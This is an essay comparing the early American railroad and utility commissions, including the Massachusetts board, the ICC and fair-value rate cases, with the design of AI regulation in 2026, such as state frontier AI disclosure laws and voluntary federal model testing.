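# Lessons for designing an AI regulator from the first American railroad and utility commissions

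## The early commissions and the AI oversight they are compared with

A regulatory commission is a public body of several members that a legislature sets up to regulate one industry continuously. American states created the first influential ones to oversee railroads, starting with Massachusetts in 1869, and Congress followed in 1887 with the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC). By 1920 most states had a commission, and many also regulated gas, electricity and telephones. Since 2023 senators, policy researchers and journalists have argued over whether the ICC is an example to follow or to avoid in regulating large technology companies, including those that build the most capable AI models.

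The founders of the commissions had to decide what powers to give them, what standard they would apply, how they would learn the facts, how their orders would be enforced and who would control them. A designer of an AI regulator has to make the same decisions, but mainly to address rare and severe harm, whereas the commissions mainly policed prices and unequal treatment.

### Why railroad prices caused so much anger

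In *Railroad Transportation*, the economist Arthur Hadley (1885) identified three main complaints against the railroads, which were that they made too much money, that their rates were too high, and that their rates were unfair between customers. He thought the complaints about profits and high rates were generally false. He put the average return on American railroads at under four percent, and the New York Central's average charge for moving a ton one mile had fallen from 2.4 cents in 1869 to about 0.8 cents. He accepted the complaint about unfairness, known as rate discrimination, which means charging customers or places different prices for similar service when no difference in cost justifies it. The Senate Select Committee on Interstate Commerce, which took testimony around the country in 1885, listed eighteen complaints against the railroads and found that nearly all of them concerned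 some form of discrimination.

Discrimination grew out of the way railroad costs work. Interest on the debt, most salaries and much of the repair bill stay the same whether a line carries a lot or a little, and one more carload adds only a small expense. So a railroad gains by carrying freight at any price above that added expense, if it could not get the business at a higher one. At a station with no other railroad and no river, it can charge as much as shippers will pay. Where it has a rival, competition drives the price down towards the bare cost of moving the cars. Hadley reported that during one rate war, railroads carried cattle from Chicago to New York for a dollar a carload.

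An invented example shows how a short trip can cost more than a long one. A railroad runs from a port to a farm town 60 miles away and on to a river city 100 miles from the port. The line costs $1,000 a week to keep up, however much it carries. Hauling a carload to the port adds $8 from the town and $10 from the city. The town ships 50 carloads a week, has no other route and will pay up to $30 each. The city ships 100 carloads a week and can send them by steamboat for $15 each, so the railroad has to match that price to get them. It therefore charges $30 for 60 miles and $15 for 100 miles. The town's freight brings in 50 × (30 − 8) = $1,100 above the hauling cost, and the city's brings in 100 × (15 − 10) = $500. After paying the $1,000 for upkeep, the railroad makes a profit of $600 a week.

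Suppose a law forbids the railroad to charge more for the shorter trip. If it cuts the town's rate to $15, it takes in 50 × 7 + 100 × 5 = $850 above hauling cost and loses $150 a week. If it raises the city's rate to $30, the steamboat takes all the city's freight, but the railroad still clears $100. The railroad will therefore give up the city's freight and keep charging the town $30.

The town still has a real grievance. With the city's $500 coming in, the railroad could cover all its costs by charging the town $18. Without the city's freight, it would need to charge $28. The cheap long-distance business makes a lower local rate possible, but nothing forces the railroad to offer one. In this example, the railroad has to charge the town $3 more than the city to cover its costs. The other $12 of the difference is monopoly profit, and a farmer at the depot cannot tell the two parts apart.

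Hadley gave a real example of the same kind. A railroad on the Delaware coast put on a daily car for local oysters at $1 per hundred pounds, but the local growers could only half fill it. The railroad filled the rest with oysters from a place farther on, and charged those growers 75 cents for the same rail journey because they had another route to market. When the local growers protested, the railroad answered that it would otherwise have to take the car off, and they chose to keep paying the dollar. Hadley printed no figures for what the car cost to run, so readers, like the growers, have only the railroad's word that it needed the extra oysters to keep the car running.

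Secret rebates were harder to defend, and Hadley thought them the worst abuse. A New York legislative committee had heard an estimate that half of the New York Central's business moved at special rates. C. M. Wicker, a former railroad official, explained the method to the Senate Select Committee. At an Iowa station with five or six grain dealers, he would pick one capable man, give him three or four cents off per hundred pounds and let him take the trade. Giving every dealer the same discount would have defeated the purpose, because the news would have got out. Sums like these barely affected the price of bread, but millers and grain dealers worked on such thin margins that, as Hadley pointed out, a few cents a bushel could put one out of business. In Ohio, a judge removed the court-appointed manager of a bankrupt railroad who had charged independent oil shippers 35 cents a barrel and Standard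 Oil 10 cents.

Shippers could sue over all this, but hardly any did. The chairman of New York's railroad commission explained to the senators that a shipper had to prove the rate unreasonable, while the railroad had nearly all the evidence, in its books and in the knowledge of its experts. This was perhaps the best argument for a standing commission. It applies to AI too, because the company that trained a model has most of the evidence about what the model can do.

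### From the Massachusetts board to the Transportation Act

Massachusetts created its board of railroad commissioners in 1869 as an advisory commission that could investigate, publish and recommend but not give binding orders. Over the next five years, several midwestern states went further with the Granger laws, named after the Grange, a farmers' organization. The name is a little misleading. According to the University of Groningen's *The Granger Laws*, city merchants pushed for regulation as hard as farmers did, and farmers in districts still waiting for a railroad tended to oppose it. Wisconsin's Potter law of 1874 was one of the strictest. According to the Wisconsin Historical Society, it sorted railroads and freight into classes, fixed maximum freight and passenger rates, and provided for a commission of three. Hadley called the result disastrous: existing railroads lost money, nobody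 built new ones, and the state repealed the law after two years. His verdict needs some discounting, because the financial panic of 1873 had also choked off railroad building in states without such a law.

The railroads challenged the Granger laws in court. The leading case, *Munn v. Illinois*, concerned grain warehouses in Chicago. The University of Groningen's *Supreme Court Case* explains that nine firms there acted together to fix the price of storage. Illinois had capped the charge, and on March 1, 1877 the Supreme Court upheld the cap by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Waite reasoned that an owner who devotes property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept public control for as long as that use lasts. He added that it did not matter that no earlier statute was quite like this one, since the business was new, fast-growing and already important. If legislators abused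 the power, he wrote, the remedy was at the polls, not in the courts. The historian George Miller counts eight such cases decided that day, which together upheld the laws of Illinois, Iowa, Minnesota and Wisconsin.

Nine years later the Court took much of this power away from the states. The Wabash railroad had charged $39 to carry a carload from Peoria, Illinois, to New York and $65 to carry the same weight from Gilman, which is 86 miles closer. Illinois law treated that as evidence of unjust discrimination. In *Wabash v. Illinois* (1886) Justice Samuel Miller agreed that the railroad had discriminated against the Gilman shippers, but held that a continuous journey across several states is interstate commerce, which only Congress can regulate. Illinois could still control the price of a trip within the state, such as one from Cairo to Chicago. Miller had joined the majority in 1877, when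 the Court's language suggested the opposite, and he admitted that the judges had not considered the question carefully then.

The ruling left interstate rates with no regulator. The House and Senate had already passed rival bills and deadlocked. The House wanted rules that courts would enforce, and the Senate wanted general standards under a commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Abolishing a Federal Agency* (2024) credits *Wabash* with adding to the pressure that produced a compromise. President Cleveland signed the compromise bill on February 4, 1887, and railroads became what the National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)* calls "the first industry subject to Federal regulation".

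The *Interstate Commerce Act* put these main duties on a railroad:

- Its charges had to be reasonable and just.
- It could not charge one customer more than another for a like service in similar conditions, whether by rebate or by any other device, or give an undue preference to any person, place or kind of traffic.
- It could not charge more for a shorter trip than for a longer one over the same line in the same direction "under substantially similar circumstances and conditions", unless the ICC granted an exception.
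- It could not pool freight or earnings with competing railroads.
- It had to print its rates, keep copies at every station, file them with the ICC, give ten days' notice of an increase and charge exactly what the schedule stated.

The words about similar circumstances left the hardest question open, since a railroad like the invented one above would argue that a city with a steamboat is not in similar circumstances to a town without one. The ban on pooling was also debatable. Wicker had told the senators that pools, where they held, ended secret rebates, but the committee answered that even the strictest pools had not done so. Congress did not ask anyone to set rates. The committee doubted that any commission could set them for hundreds of different lines, and trusted publicity instead. The new ICC had five members and could summon witnesses and papers. It could condemn a rate but not set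 a new one, and it needed a court to enforce its orders.

The Hepburn Act of 1906 gave the ICC stronger powers, including the power to set maximum rates. In 1907 Wisconsin and New York put gas and electric companies under state commissions, and most other states followed. The federal government ran the railroads during the First World War, and the Transportation Act of 1920 set the terms of their return to private control. According to the Congressional Research Service, the ICC's job from then on was the broader one of managing the industry. Congress abolished the ICC at the end of 1995 and gave most of its remaining functions to a new Surface Transportation Board.

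### Frontier developers and the oversight they face

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. As of December 2026, no single American regulator is responsible for these companies. They partly oversee themselves, publishing policies on how they test models and when they would hold one back, but they can rewrite those policies. Government institutes in the United States and Britain test some models by agreement with the developers. General law also applies. Lina Khan, as chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said there was "no AI exception to the laws on the books". Brookings' *Artificial intelligence is another reason for a new digital agency* quotes her but objects that those laws were written for an industrial economy. A few states, including California, require the largest developers to publish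 safety plans and report serious incidents. The European Union goes further. Since August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine the companies that provide them. Congress has bills before it but has passed nothing comparable.

| | Railroad in the 1880s | Frontier developer in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Costs | Heavy fixed costs; one more carload adds little | Heavy cost of training a model; one more answer adds little |
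| Competition | Often one carrier at a country station, several between big cities | A few leaders, with cheaper downloadable models some months behind |
| Who holds the facts | The company, in its books | The company, in its test results and logs |
| Main public worry | Unequal and secret prices | Rare, severe harm, such as a major cyberattack |
| Who gets hurt | Mostly shippers, who deal with the company and can complain | Often outsiders who never dealt with the company |
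| Evidence of trouble | A great many shipments to compare | Few serious events, some without precedent |
| Pace of change | Steel rails and bigger cars spread over about fifteen years | New models every few months |
| Location | Track stays where it is | A model can run in, or be copied to, another country |

The similarity in costs is of little help in designing an AI regulator, because hardly anyone wants one to cap prices. The difference in who gets hurt matters more. The 1887 Act relied heavily on complaints, which was workable because a miller could read the rates posted at the station and see that he paid more than his rival. Nobody files a complaint about a model that has not yet failed, so an AI regulator that waited for complaints would learn of the worst cases too late.

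### Who uses the comparison, and for what

Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham cited the ICC as one model for regulating technology companies in a *New York Times* article promoting their bill for a Digital Consumer Protection Commission. The bill, introduced on July 27, 2023, would have the commission regulate online platforms such as Facebook, Google and Amazon. The largest platforms would need a license and could lose it for repeated violations (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren, Graham Unveil Bipartisan Bill to Rein in Big Tech*, 2023). The comparison with the ICC is fairly close for platforms. The bill would ban a dominant platform from favoring its own products over those of the businesses that depend on it, a practice that railroad lawyers in 1887 would have considered undue preference.

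AI came into their argument later. In January 2024 Warren and Graham joined Senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch in a letter that asked the Senate majority leader to back a new agency and warned that AI could make existing harms worse. *Warren, Bennet, Graham, Welch, Urge Leader Schumer to Support New Agency* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2024) lists the Food and Drug Administration, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Federal Aviation Administration as precedents. Food, drug and aviation regulators exist largely to prevent physical harm, which makes them more like AI oversight than a body that regulated freight rates.

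Writers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization, use the history differently. They want a specialized federal agency with well-paid experts, but reject "utility style micromanagement" as too slow for AI. The agency would identify a risk, bring in industry experts to help draft a code of conduct, decide whether the code was good enough and penalize companies that broke it. This proposal keeps the idea of a permanent expert body but drops the later commissions' detailed control of prices and service.

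The critics think the independent commission is itself the problem. Langlois (2023), an economist at the University of Connecticut, argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that the record of the ICC and the FCC should make people hesitate to create another one. Boehm (2024) made the case at greater length in *Elizabeth Warren's Terrible Model for Tech Regulation*, written for the libertarian magazine *Reason*. He follows the economist Milton Friedman, who in 1980 used the ICC to illustrate what he called "the natural history of government intervention": reformers and interested parties together win a new agency, and the interested parties then try to use its power for their own benefit. This is usually called capture, meaning that a regulator consistently serves the industry it regulates at the public's expense. Boehm's main example is trucking. Congress put truckers under the ICC in 1935 after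 the railroads lobbied it, and newcomers then found it very hard to get the certificate they needed to operate across state lines. He adds that rail shipping rates have fallen by 40 percent after inflation in the roughly forty years since Congress loosened the rules, a figure from the railroads' trade association.

This is good evidence against letting a regulator decide who may enter a business and what they may charge. It is weaker evidence about the commission of 1887, which could do neither. It may also overstate the ICC's role in the railroads' long decline, which Boehm attributes in good part to the commission, while the Congressional Research Service points to the Great Depression and competition from trucks. But Friedman's mechanism doesn't depend on prices, because it needs only an industry that cares more than anyone else, year after year, about what the agency does. Frontier developers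 fit that description. His warning would apply first to Brookings' plan to have industry experts help write the codes of conduct.

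## Choosing between publicity and the power to give orders

A legislature creating a regulator must first decide whether the regulator can give orders or only investigate and publish its findings. Massachusetts chose publicity, Illinois and Georgia chose orders, and Iowa switched approaches twice. American AI law in 2026 is closer to the Massachusetts model, so the conditions that made that model work matter for AI regulation.

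### How the Massachusetts board got its way

The Massachusetts law of 1869 created a board of three members, whom the governor appointed for staggered three-year terms. Nobody who worked for a railroad in the state or owned its stock could serve. The board could inspect any line and require companies to supply any contract or list of rates. If the board thought a company should make repairs, add cars or lower a fare, it wrote to the company and described the matter in its annual report to the legislature. If a company broke the law and ignored a warning, the board passed the case to the attorney general. Twenty voters could ask their town's officials to bring a complaint, and could go to the board themselves if the officials refused.

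Charles Francis Adams Jr., a lawyer who had made his name writing about railroads, guided the board for its first ten years. Crafts's admiring 1883 account, *State Railroad Commissions*, calls him the reputed author of the law. Adams compared the board to a lens that would focus the scattered rays of public opinion on a single corporation. The members heard complaints in public, judged who was right and published their reasons. They had little else to rely on, so a run of careless decisions would have cost them their influence. They often decided for the railroad, and explained those decisions just as openly. Railroad managers came to value this, and some asked the board for advice about their own obligations.

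Rates were a harder test. When the legislature asked whether it should cut them by law, the board advised against it, because the railroads differed so much that a reasonable rate for one might ruin another. It asked the companies to cut rates themselves, and a few made some cuts. One general manager replied in 1871 that he didn't suppose the board seriously meant to advise experienced railroad men about the details of their work. The board then made a much more drastic proposal, that the state buy the Fitchburg Railroad and run it cheaply so that the other lines would have to follow. The legislature refused, and the board dropped the idea.

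Railroad managers usually defended their rates by saying that they only just covered expenses and a fair dividend. The board could not check this, because every company kept its books differently and some counted permanent improvements as running costs. It asked the legislature for uniform accounts, and a law of 1876 let it prescribe them. The companies' own accountants helped to design the system. This was a modest power to give orders, but publicity depended on it, because nobody could embarrass a railroad over its charges without comparable figures.

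The board also used this approach in labor disputes. When engineers on the Boston and Maine Railroad went on strike in February 1877, the board had no authority to order them back to work or to raise their pay. It held hearings and published its findings, and Adams later offered the case as proof that publicity could substitute for compulsory arbitration. Publicity suited a strike well because passengers were losing trains every day and both sides wanted their sympathy. The biographical entry *Adams Jr., Charles Francis (1835-1915)* lists settling labor disputes among the board's early successes, although it describes the board as having prestige but "little effective power".

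Crafts disagrees about the power to give orders. He reports that companies promptly followed nearly every recommendation the board made on individual complaints. His evidence on the general level of rates is weaker, because he mentions many voluntary cuts but gives no figures. A board that needs the companies' consent may also learn to ask only for what they will accept. Publicity probably settled individual complaints well but had much less effect on overall rates.

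The board also gained some binding powers. By 1882 a company could not open a new line until the board had examined it and certified that it appeared safe, and one railroad could not cross another at the same level without the board's consent. The board could also revise the charges for carrying milk, but it could not set ordinary freight rates. In effect, the legislature relied mostly on persuasion for prices, where a company could correct a mistake later, and gave the board a veto over some safety matters, where a mistake could kill people.

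Several features of Massachusetts made persuasion work. The board dealt with a fairly small group of managers it met year after year. Boston's daily newspapers could carry its findings, and when investors asked the board to examine a company's books, the law required it to publish the results in them. No one disputed the state's right to regulate, because the legislature had reserved it when granting the railroads' charters. The legislature could also turn a recommendation into law if a company refused it. According to Crafts, the more prudent managers accepted the board in 1869 because they feared something stricter if they defeated it. Persuasion also suited the harm, because a shipper who had paid too much could wait some months for a report and still benefit from a lower rate on the next shipment.

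### Stronger commissions in Illinois, Georgia and Iowa

Adams doubted that a board like his could have worked farther west in the early 1870s, because neither side would have listened to it. Railroad officials there commonly said they would ignore the new laws. When California's commissioners asked one company for passes to travel over its line, the company sent the passes with a note denying that the law was valid.

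Illinois gave its commission more power. Under an 1873 law, the commissioners drew up a schedule of reasonable maximum rates for each railroad, and courts had to treat the schedule as prima facie evidence, meaning that it counted as correct unless the railroad proved otherwise. If the schedule allowed 20 cents and a railroad charged 25, the state only had to show the two numbers, and the railroad then had to prove that 25 cents was reasonable. This reversed the burden of proof that had discouraged shippers from suing. Georgia gave its new commission a similar job in 1879. By 1883, Missouri had made its commissioners' rate decisions binding and penalized companies that charged more.

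Iowa tried three arrangements in fourteen years:

- **1874:** The legislature wrote maximum rates into the statute itself. It wanted to protect shippers in towns with only one railroad.
- **1878:** It repealed those rates and created an advisory commission on the Massachusetts plan. This was meant to cure the rigidity of the old law, which lawmakers could adjust only when they next met and which critics blamed for keeping new railroads away.
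- **1888:** It told the commission to set maximum rates, with the same prima facie force as in Illinois. After ten years of recommendations, shippers were still complaining of discrimination.

The Iowa commission of 1878 dealt with companies that ran through several states and had many of their owners in the East. Adams expected publicity to work especially well on such owners, because bad news about a distant property would alarm them. Iowa's lawmakers evidently stopped believing this and no longer trusted publicity alone. Their change of mind does not prove that the advisory commission had failed, since angry voters can demand more than even a good regulator delivers.

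### Why legislatures did not leave rates to statutes or juries

A state could set enforceable limits on rates without a commission. It could fix the rates by statute, as Iowa did in 1874, or forbid "unreasonable" rates and let juries decide which rates were unreasonable.

Rates set by statute were clear but crude. The British Parliament had tried them, and one 1844 charter ran to 381 sections and capped the charge for carrying a pig at a penny a mile. No legislature could keep a list like that up to date for dozens of railroads as their costs and traffic changed. A commission worked all year and could revise one rate without reopening the rest.

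Juries had the opposite defect. A jury could fit its verdict to the case, but a railroad manager could not predict it. *The Origins of the Novice Administrative State* (Glock 2023) traces how courts came to treat this unpredictability as a reason to prefer commissions. Kentucky's highest court objected to a law that punished any rate a jury found unreasonable, because another jury might disagree. One court rejected a Tennessee law even though a commission made the first decision on each rate, because juries still settled the damages. In Iowa, by contrast, Justice David Brewer upheld the commission law on this point, because a railroad could read the commission's schedule and know what it could charge. Kentucky later had its commission fix the rates, and the Supreme Court upheld that law in 1902.

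Apart from the desire for certainty, railroads had reason to prefer a commission because juries could award large damages against them. In the debates on the federal Act of 1887, one senator complained that juries often gave five or ten times as much in damages against a railroad as they would in other cases. Glock regards the change partly as a loss, because commissions took over fact-finding that the Constitution had left to ordinary citizens. His objection is reasonable when the question is how much a past injury was worth, but weaker when somebody has to set a price in advance for thousands of shipments, which no single jury could do.

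The same difficulty arises with AI. If a law required developers only to take "reasonable" care before releasing a model, a company would have to guess how a jury would judge its decision after a disaster. Detailed safety rules in a statute would be out of date within months. Both problems are reasons to prefer a standing body that can publish a rule and revise it. The states that have legislated so far have mostly required each company to write down its own rules instead.

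### What three states make AI developers disclose

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 cover AI models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, which only very large training runs exceed. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), by the policy research group Future of Privacy Forum, compares the three laws and shows how similar they are. Each requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, publish a report when it releases a new model, and tell the state about serious incidents.

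| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Signed in December 2025; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Signed July 6, 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later |
| Time allowed for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |
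| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yes, every year |

Illinois was the first state to require outside safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together amount to a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same models everywhere. That standard will last only as long as Congress does not override the laws.

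The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates final passage, shows how the approach works. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A large developer must publish its framework, comply with it and justify any material change within 30 days. If it breaks its own framework, the attorney general can sue for a penalty. This gives the developer the certainty that railroads wanted from a rate schedule, but the developer writes the framework itself. It has an incentive to promise little, because a vague commitment is harder to break than a precise one. The yearly audit mainly checks whether the developer did what the law and its framework require. It doesn't set a level of safety that every developer must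 reach.

The bill also allows wide exceptions to publicity. A developer can black out trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security if released, though it generally has to describe what it removed and why. Its incident reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law. Starting in 2029, the state emergency management agency is to produce a yearly report that combines the incidents without naming the companies.

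Adams's board, by contrast, named the railroad, set out the facts and let customers, investors and legislators draw their conclusions. If Illinois reports that there were four serious incidents last year without naming the developers, nobody outside the government will know which companies to avoid or press for changes, and companies with clean records will get no credit for them. There are decent reasons for the secrecy, since a detailed account of a break-in might help the next attacker and companies may report more frankly in private. But when the public cannot apply pressure, officials have to, and the bill gives them few ways to do it. They can pass a report to lawmakers or other agencies, and the attorney general can seek penalties for violations, but the bill does not let them keep a dangerous model off the market.

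### Federal review that depends on consent

The federal government has even less authority over new models. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Executive Order 14409, 2026) opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". As Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains, the order directs officials to develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks. It also directs them to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The order expressly avoids creating a compulsory license or approval.

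White House officials finished a voluntary framework for testing AI models on August 3, 2026, but did not release the document, its measures or its starting date, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The document was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Late that month, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment with the White House to independent audits and strong internal controls. Duball quotes a description of the commitment as "morally binding" in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

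The voluntary federal review of AI models is weaker than an advisory commission. The Massachusetts railroad board could not set a freight rate, but it could demand a company's contracts and publish its conclusions. Federal reviewers see a model only if the developer lets them. Keeping the tests secret is understandable, because a public list of what a model can break into would help criminals. The reviewers may still do some good, since a developer could fix the flaws they find and has reasons to stay on good terms with the government. But if a company declines the review or ignores the result, the public may never hear of it. The government could at least publish which companies took part and whether they acted on its advice, without revealing how an attack works.

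### Which Massachusetts conditions hold for AI

Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so officials can deal with the same people repeatedly, and newspapers follow these companies closely. The threat of stricter law is also real in some states. CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers* reports that SB 315 passed both houses almost unanimously. A developer in Illinois has some of the same reasons to cooperate that prudent railroad managers had in 1869. The threat of stricter federal law is less convincing, because Congress might instead stop the states from acting.

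The public is much less able to judge AI safety reports than it was to judge railroad rates. A shipper could tell that 30 cents was more than 20, but few readers can tell from a safety report whether a company tested a model hard enough. The results are also difficult to compare if each company chooses its own tests. Adams had the same problem with railroad accounts, and the remedy could be similar. A regulator could require every large developer to run some of the same tests and report the results in the same form. It would have to change those tests often, because developers could train their models to do well on them. Even so, an imperfect common test would be more useful than reports that measure different things.

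Publicity works best on a company that will repeat its behavior and has time to change. A railroad that ignored the board in the spring would still be charging the same rate when the legislature next met, but an AI developer can release a model and replace it before lawmakers have acted on a report about it. Publicity is also a poor safeguard against a single severe event, such as a major cyberattack. And once a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, the developer cannot recall the copies.

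Massachusetts required an inspection before a new railroad line could open. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a power to delay a release, or suspend a model, when there is good evidence of severe danger. The regulator could rely on publicity for most other matters, such as whether companies keep their promises and how their safety practices compare. This design is closer to what Massachusetts did than a purely advisory regulator would be.

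An inspection power would be harder to use well on AI than on a railroad. An engineer could examine a bridge and usually tell whether it would carry a train, but a test of an AI model can miss an ability that appears later. A regulator with a veto would therefore sometimes clear a dangerous model or delay a harmless one. A veto on release would also not cover models that a developer uses only internally. The Illinois bill covers internal use through confidential summaries of the developer's own risk assessments, normally every three months, so the state would learn about a risk only after the company had identified it.

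## Setting fair and lawful rates

A commission that can change a company's prices needs a standard for judging them. Most statutes required charges to be reasonable but left commissioners and judges to decide what that meant. For about fifty years they tried to define "reasonable" with a calculation, and most of the trouble came from one number in it, the value of the company's property. An AI regulator will probably never set prices, but several AI laws also depend heavily on a single number, the amount of computing used to train a model.

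### From complaint to price list

A rate case began when customers complained about a price, the company asked for an increase, or the commission opened its own inquiry. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Power Commission et al. v. Hope Natural Gas Co* (1944) describes one in detail. The case came later than the first commissions, and its regulator was a federal agency that controlled the price of gas sold across state lines, but the steps were much the same as in earlier state cases.

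In July 1938 the cities of Cleveland and Akron complained that Hope, a West Virginia gas company owned by Standard Oil of New Jersey, was charging too much for the gas it sent to Ohio. The Federal Power Commission widened the inquiry to all of Hope's interstate rates and held hearings on its costs, using 1940 as a test year. It then calculated the rate base, the value on which a regulator allows a company to earn a return. The commission started with the plant's original cost of about $52.0 million, subtracted $22.3 million for wear and used-up gas wells, and added $4.1 million for working cash and a few other items, arriving at $33.7 million.

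Hope asked for a return of 8 percent and the commission allowed 6.5 percent, or about $2.2 million a year. Hope was earning $5.8 million, so the commission ordered it to cut its revenue by the difference, $3.6 million. The price Hope charged its largest customer for a thousand cubic feet of gas had to fall from 36.5 cents to 29.5 cents. The commission issued the order in May 1942, almost four years after the complaint.

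Behind all this is a simple formula:

Required revenue = operating expenses + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × rate base)

Depreciation is the yearly charge for equipment that is wearing out. The return has to cover interest to lenders and dividends to shareholders. Suppose a gas company has operating expenses of $20 million, depreciation of $3 million and taxes of $1 million. Its plant cost $80 million to build but would cost $120 million today because prices have risen. The commission allows a return of 6 percent, and the company sells 24 million units of gas a year.

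| | Rate base at original cost | Rate base at replacement cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rate base | $80 million | $120 million |
| Return at 6 percent | $4.8 million | $7.2 million |
| Expenses, depreciation and taxes | $24 million | $24 million |
| Required revenue | $28.8 million | $31.2 million |
| Average price per unit | $1.20 | $1.30 |

The gas, the pipes and the running costs are the same in both columns. Customers pay $2.4 million a year more in the second only because the commission valued the plant differently. Investors who put in $80 million then earn 9 percent on it instead of 6.

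After a commission had settled the total revenue a company could collect, somebody still had to decide how much of it should come from households and how much from factories, or how to divide it among thousands of kinds of freight, and this revived the old arguments about discrimination.

### The "fair value" test

In 1877 the U.S. Supreme Court told companies that disliked a state's rates to take their complaint to the voters. Gillman, Graber and Whittington explain in *Smyth v. Ames* that by 1890 the Court had changed its mind and required federal judges to check whether state rates were reasonable, to protect investors' property. In its decision in *Smyth v. Ames* (1898), the Court gave judges a test for reasonableness.

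In 1893, Nebraska passed a law that cut local freight rates by an average of 29.5 percent. The railroads argued that they had a right to charge enough to cover their running costs, the interest on all their debt and a dividend on all their stock. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because some railroads had issued far more stock and bonds than their property was worth, and shippers did not have to pay a return on the excess. But it also held that a company was entitled to a fair return on the fair value of the property it used for the public, and that a rate that denied it this return was unconstitutional.

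To find the fair value, a court had to consider the original cost of construction, the money spent on permanent improvements, the amount and market value of the company's stock and bonds, the present cost of construction, the probable earnings under the new rates and the operating expenses. It had to give each the weight that was "just and right in each case", and the justices said other things might matter too. They did not explain how to combine these factors, and they hardly needed to in this case. They believed most of the railroads would have lost money on their local business under Nebraska's rates, so the rates would have been too low on almost any valuation.

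Some items on the list were also circular. A company's market value depends on the profit investors expect, and that profit depends on the rate the court is supposed to judge. Suppose the gas company's investors want a 6 percent return. If its rates bring in $28.8 million, it has $4.8 million left for them, and they will pay $80 million for the company. If its rates bring in $31.2 million, it has $7.2 million left and is worth $120 million. If the commission cuts its revenue to $27 million, it has $3 million left and is worth $50 million. In all three cases the company earns exactly 6 percent on its market value, so a commission that used market value would approve whatever rate it started from.

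Justice Louis Brandeis later called this a "vicious circle" in the U.S. Supreme Court case *S. W. Tel. Co. v. Pub. Serv. Comm* (1923). He explained that it was why courts and commissions fell back on construction costs, either the plant's original cost or the cost of rebuilding it.

### The refused increases of 1911

Brandeis had faced this problem earlier, as a Boston lawyer representing eastern shippers. Until 1910 a railroad could raise an interstate rate and leave shippers to challenge it. That year the Mann-Elkins Act let the ICC suspend an increase while it investigated, and made the railroad prove that the new rate was reasonable. Railroads in the East and the West soon asked for general increases, largely to pay for higher wages. Brandeis argued that they should save the money through better management. One of his witnesses, the efficiency engineer Harrington Emerson, estimated that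 American railroads wasted a million dollars a day. In February 1911 the ICC refused both sets of increases because the railroads had not shown that they needed the money.

The historian Albro Martin attacked these decisions in *Enterprise Denied* (1971). He argued that traffic was growing quickly after 1900 and that railroads needed huge sums for second tracks, terminals and cars, which they could raise only if investors expected decent profits. But wages and material prices were going up, and the ICC would not let rates rise to match. Investors put their savings elsewhere, and the railroads fell behind. They could not cope with the traffic of the First World War, so the government took them over at the end of 1917.

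According to figures Brandeis cited in 1923, wholesale prices in 1914 were 50 percent above their 1897 low. The average charge for carrying a ton of freight one mile stayed close to three-quarters of a cent for most of that time, so a dollar of freight revenue bought about a third less in 1914 than in 1897.

There are several replies to Martin. Bigger engines and fuller cars had made each ton cheaper to carry, so profits did not have to fall when rates stayed flat. Investment also slowed for other reasons, including the financial panic of 1907, the near-completion of the network and the growing supply of industrial stocks. The jam of 1917 happened partly because too many trains were heading for the same eastern ports, where loaded cars sat waiting for ships. The ICC also eventually granted the eastern railroads most of a 5 percent rate increase in December 1914.

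That last reply also supports Martin's argument, because it took nearly four years. He is probably right that the ICC was too slow to let rates follow costs, and that this discouraged some investment. It's much harder to believe that a few refused increases explain the railroads' long decline, because cars and trucks would have taken a lot of their business anyway. The 1911 decision was also more defensible than its later reputation suggests, because the ICC had only the railroads' own account of what their property was worth, and many people suspected that account was inflated.

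### Valuing every railroad in the country

Congress tried to settle the matter with the Valuation Act of March 1, 1913, which told the ICC to find the value of all railroad property. *Federal Valuation of the Railroads in the United States* credits a 1911 report by a federal commission on railroad stocks and bonds with doing most to bring about the Act. Arthur Hadley, the economist who had written about railroad discrimination in 1885 and was by then president of Yale, headed the commission. *Administrative Bodies* (1927), a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, describes the Act as a response to a public belief that the railroads had issued too much stock and debt. It adds that Congress did not say whether the ICC was to find a value for setting rates or for buying the railroads out, which could be quite different figures.

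The ICC began by taking an inventory of the railroads' property. Engineers walked the lines and recorded the position of every crossing, culvert and bridge to the nearest foot, and appraisers valued the land next to the track. The National Archives' *ICC Railroad Valuation Records* puts the surviving papers at about 11,000 cubic feet. The railroads had to do much of the work, and they kept duplicate records so they could contest the results.

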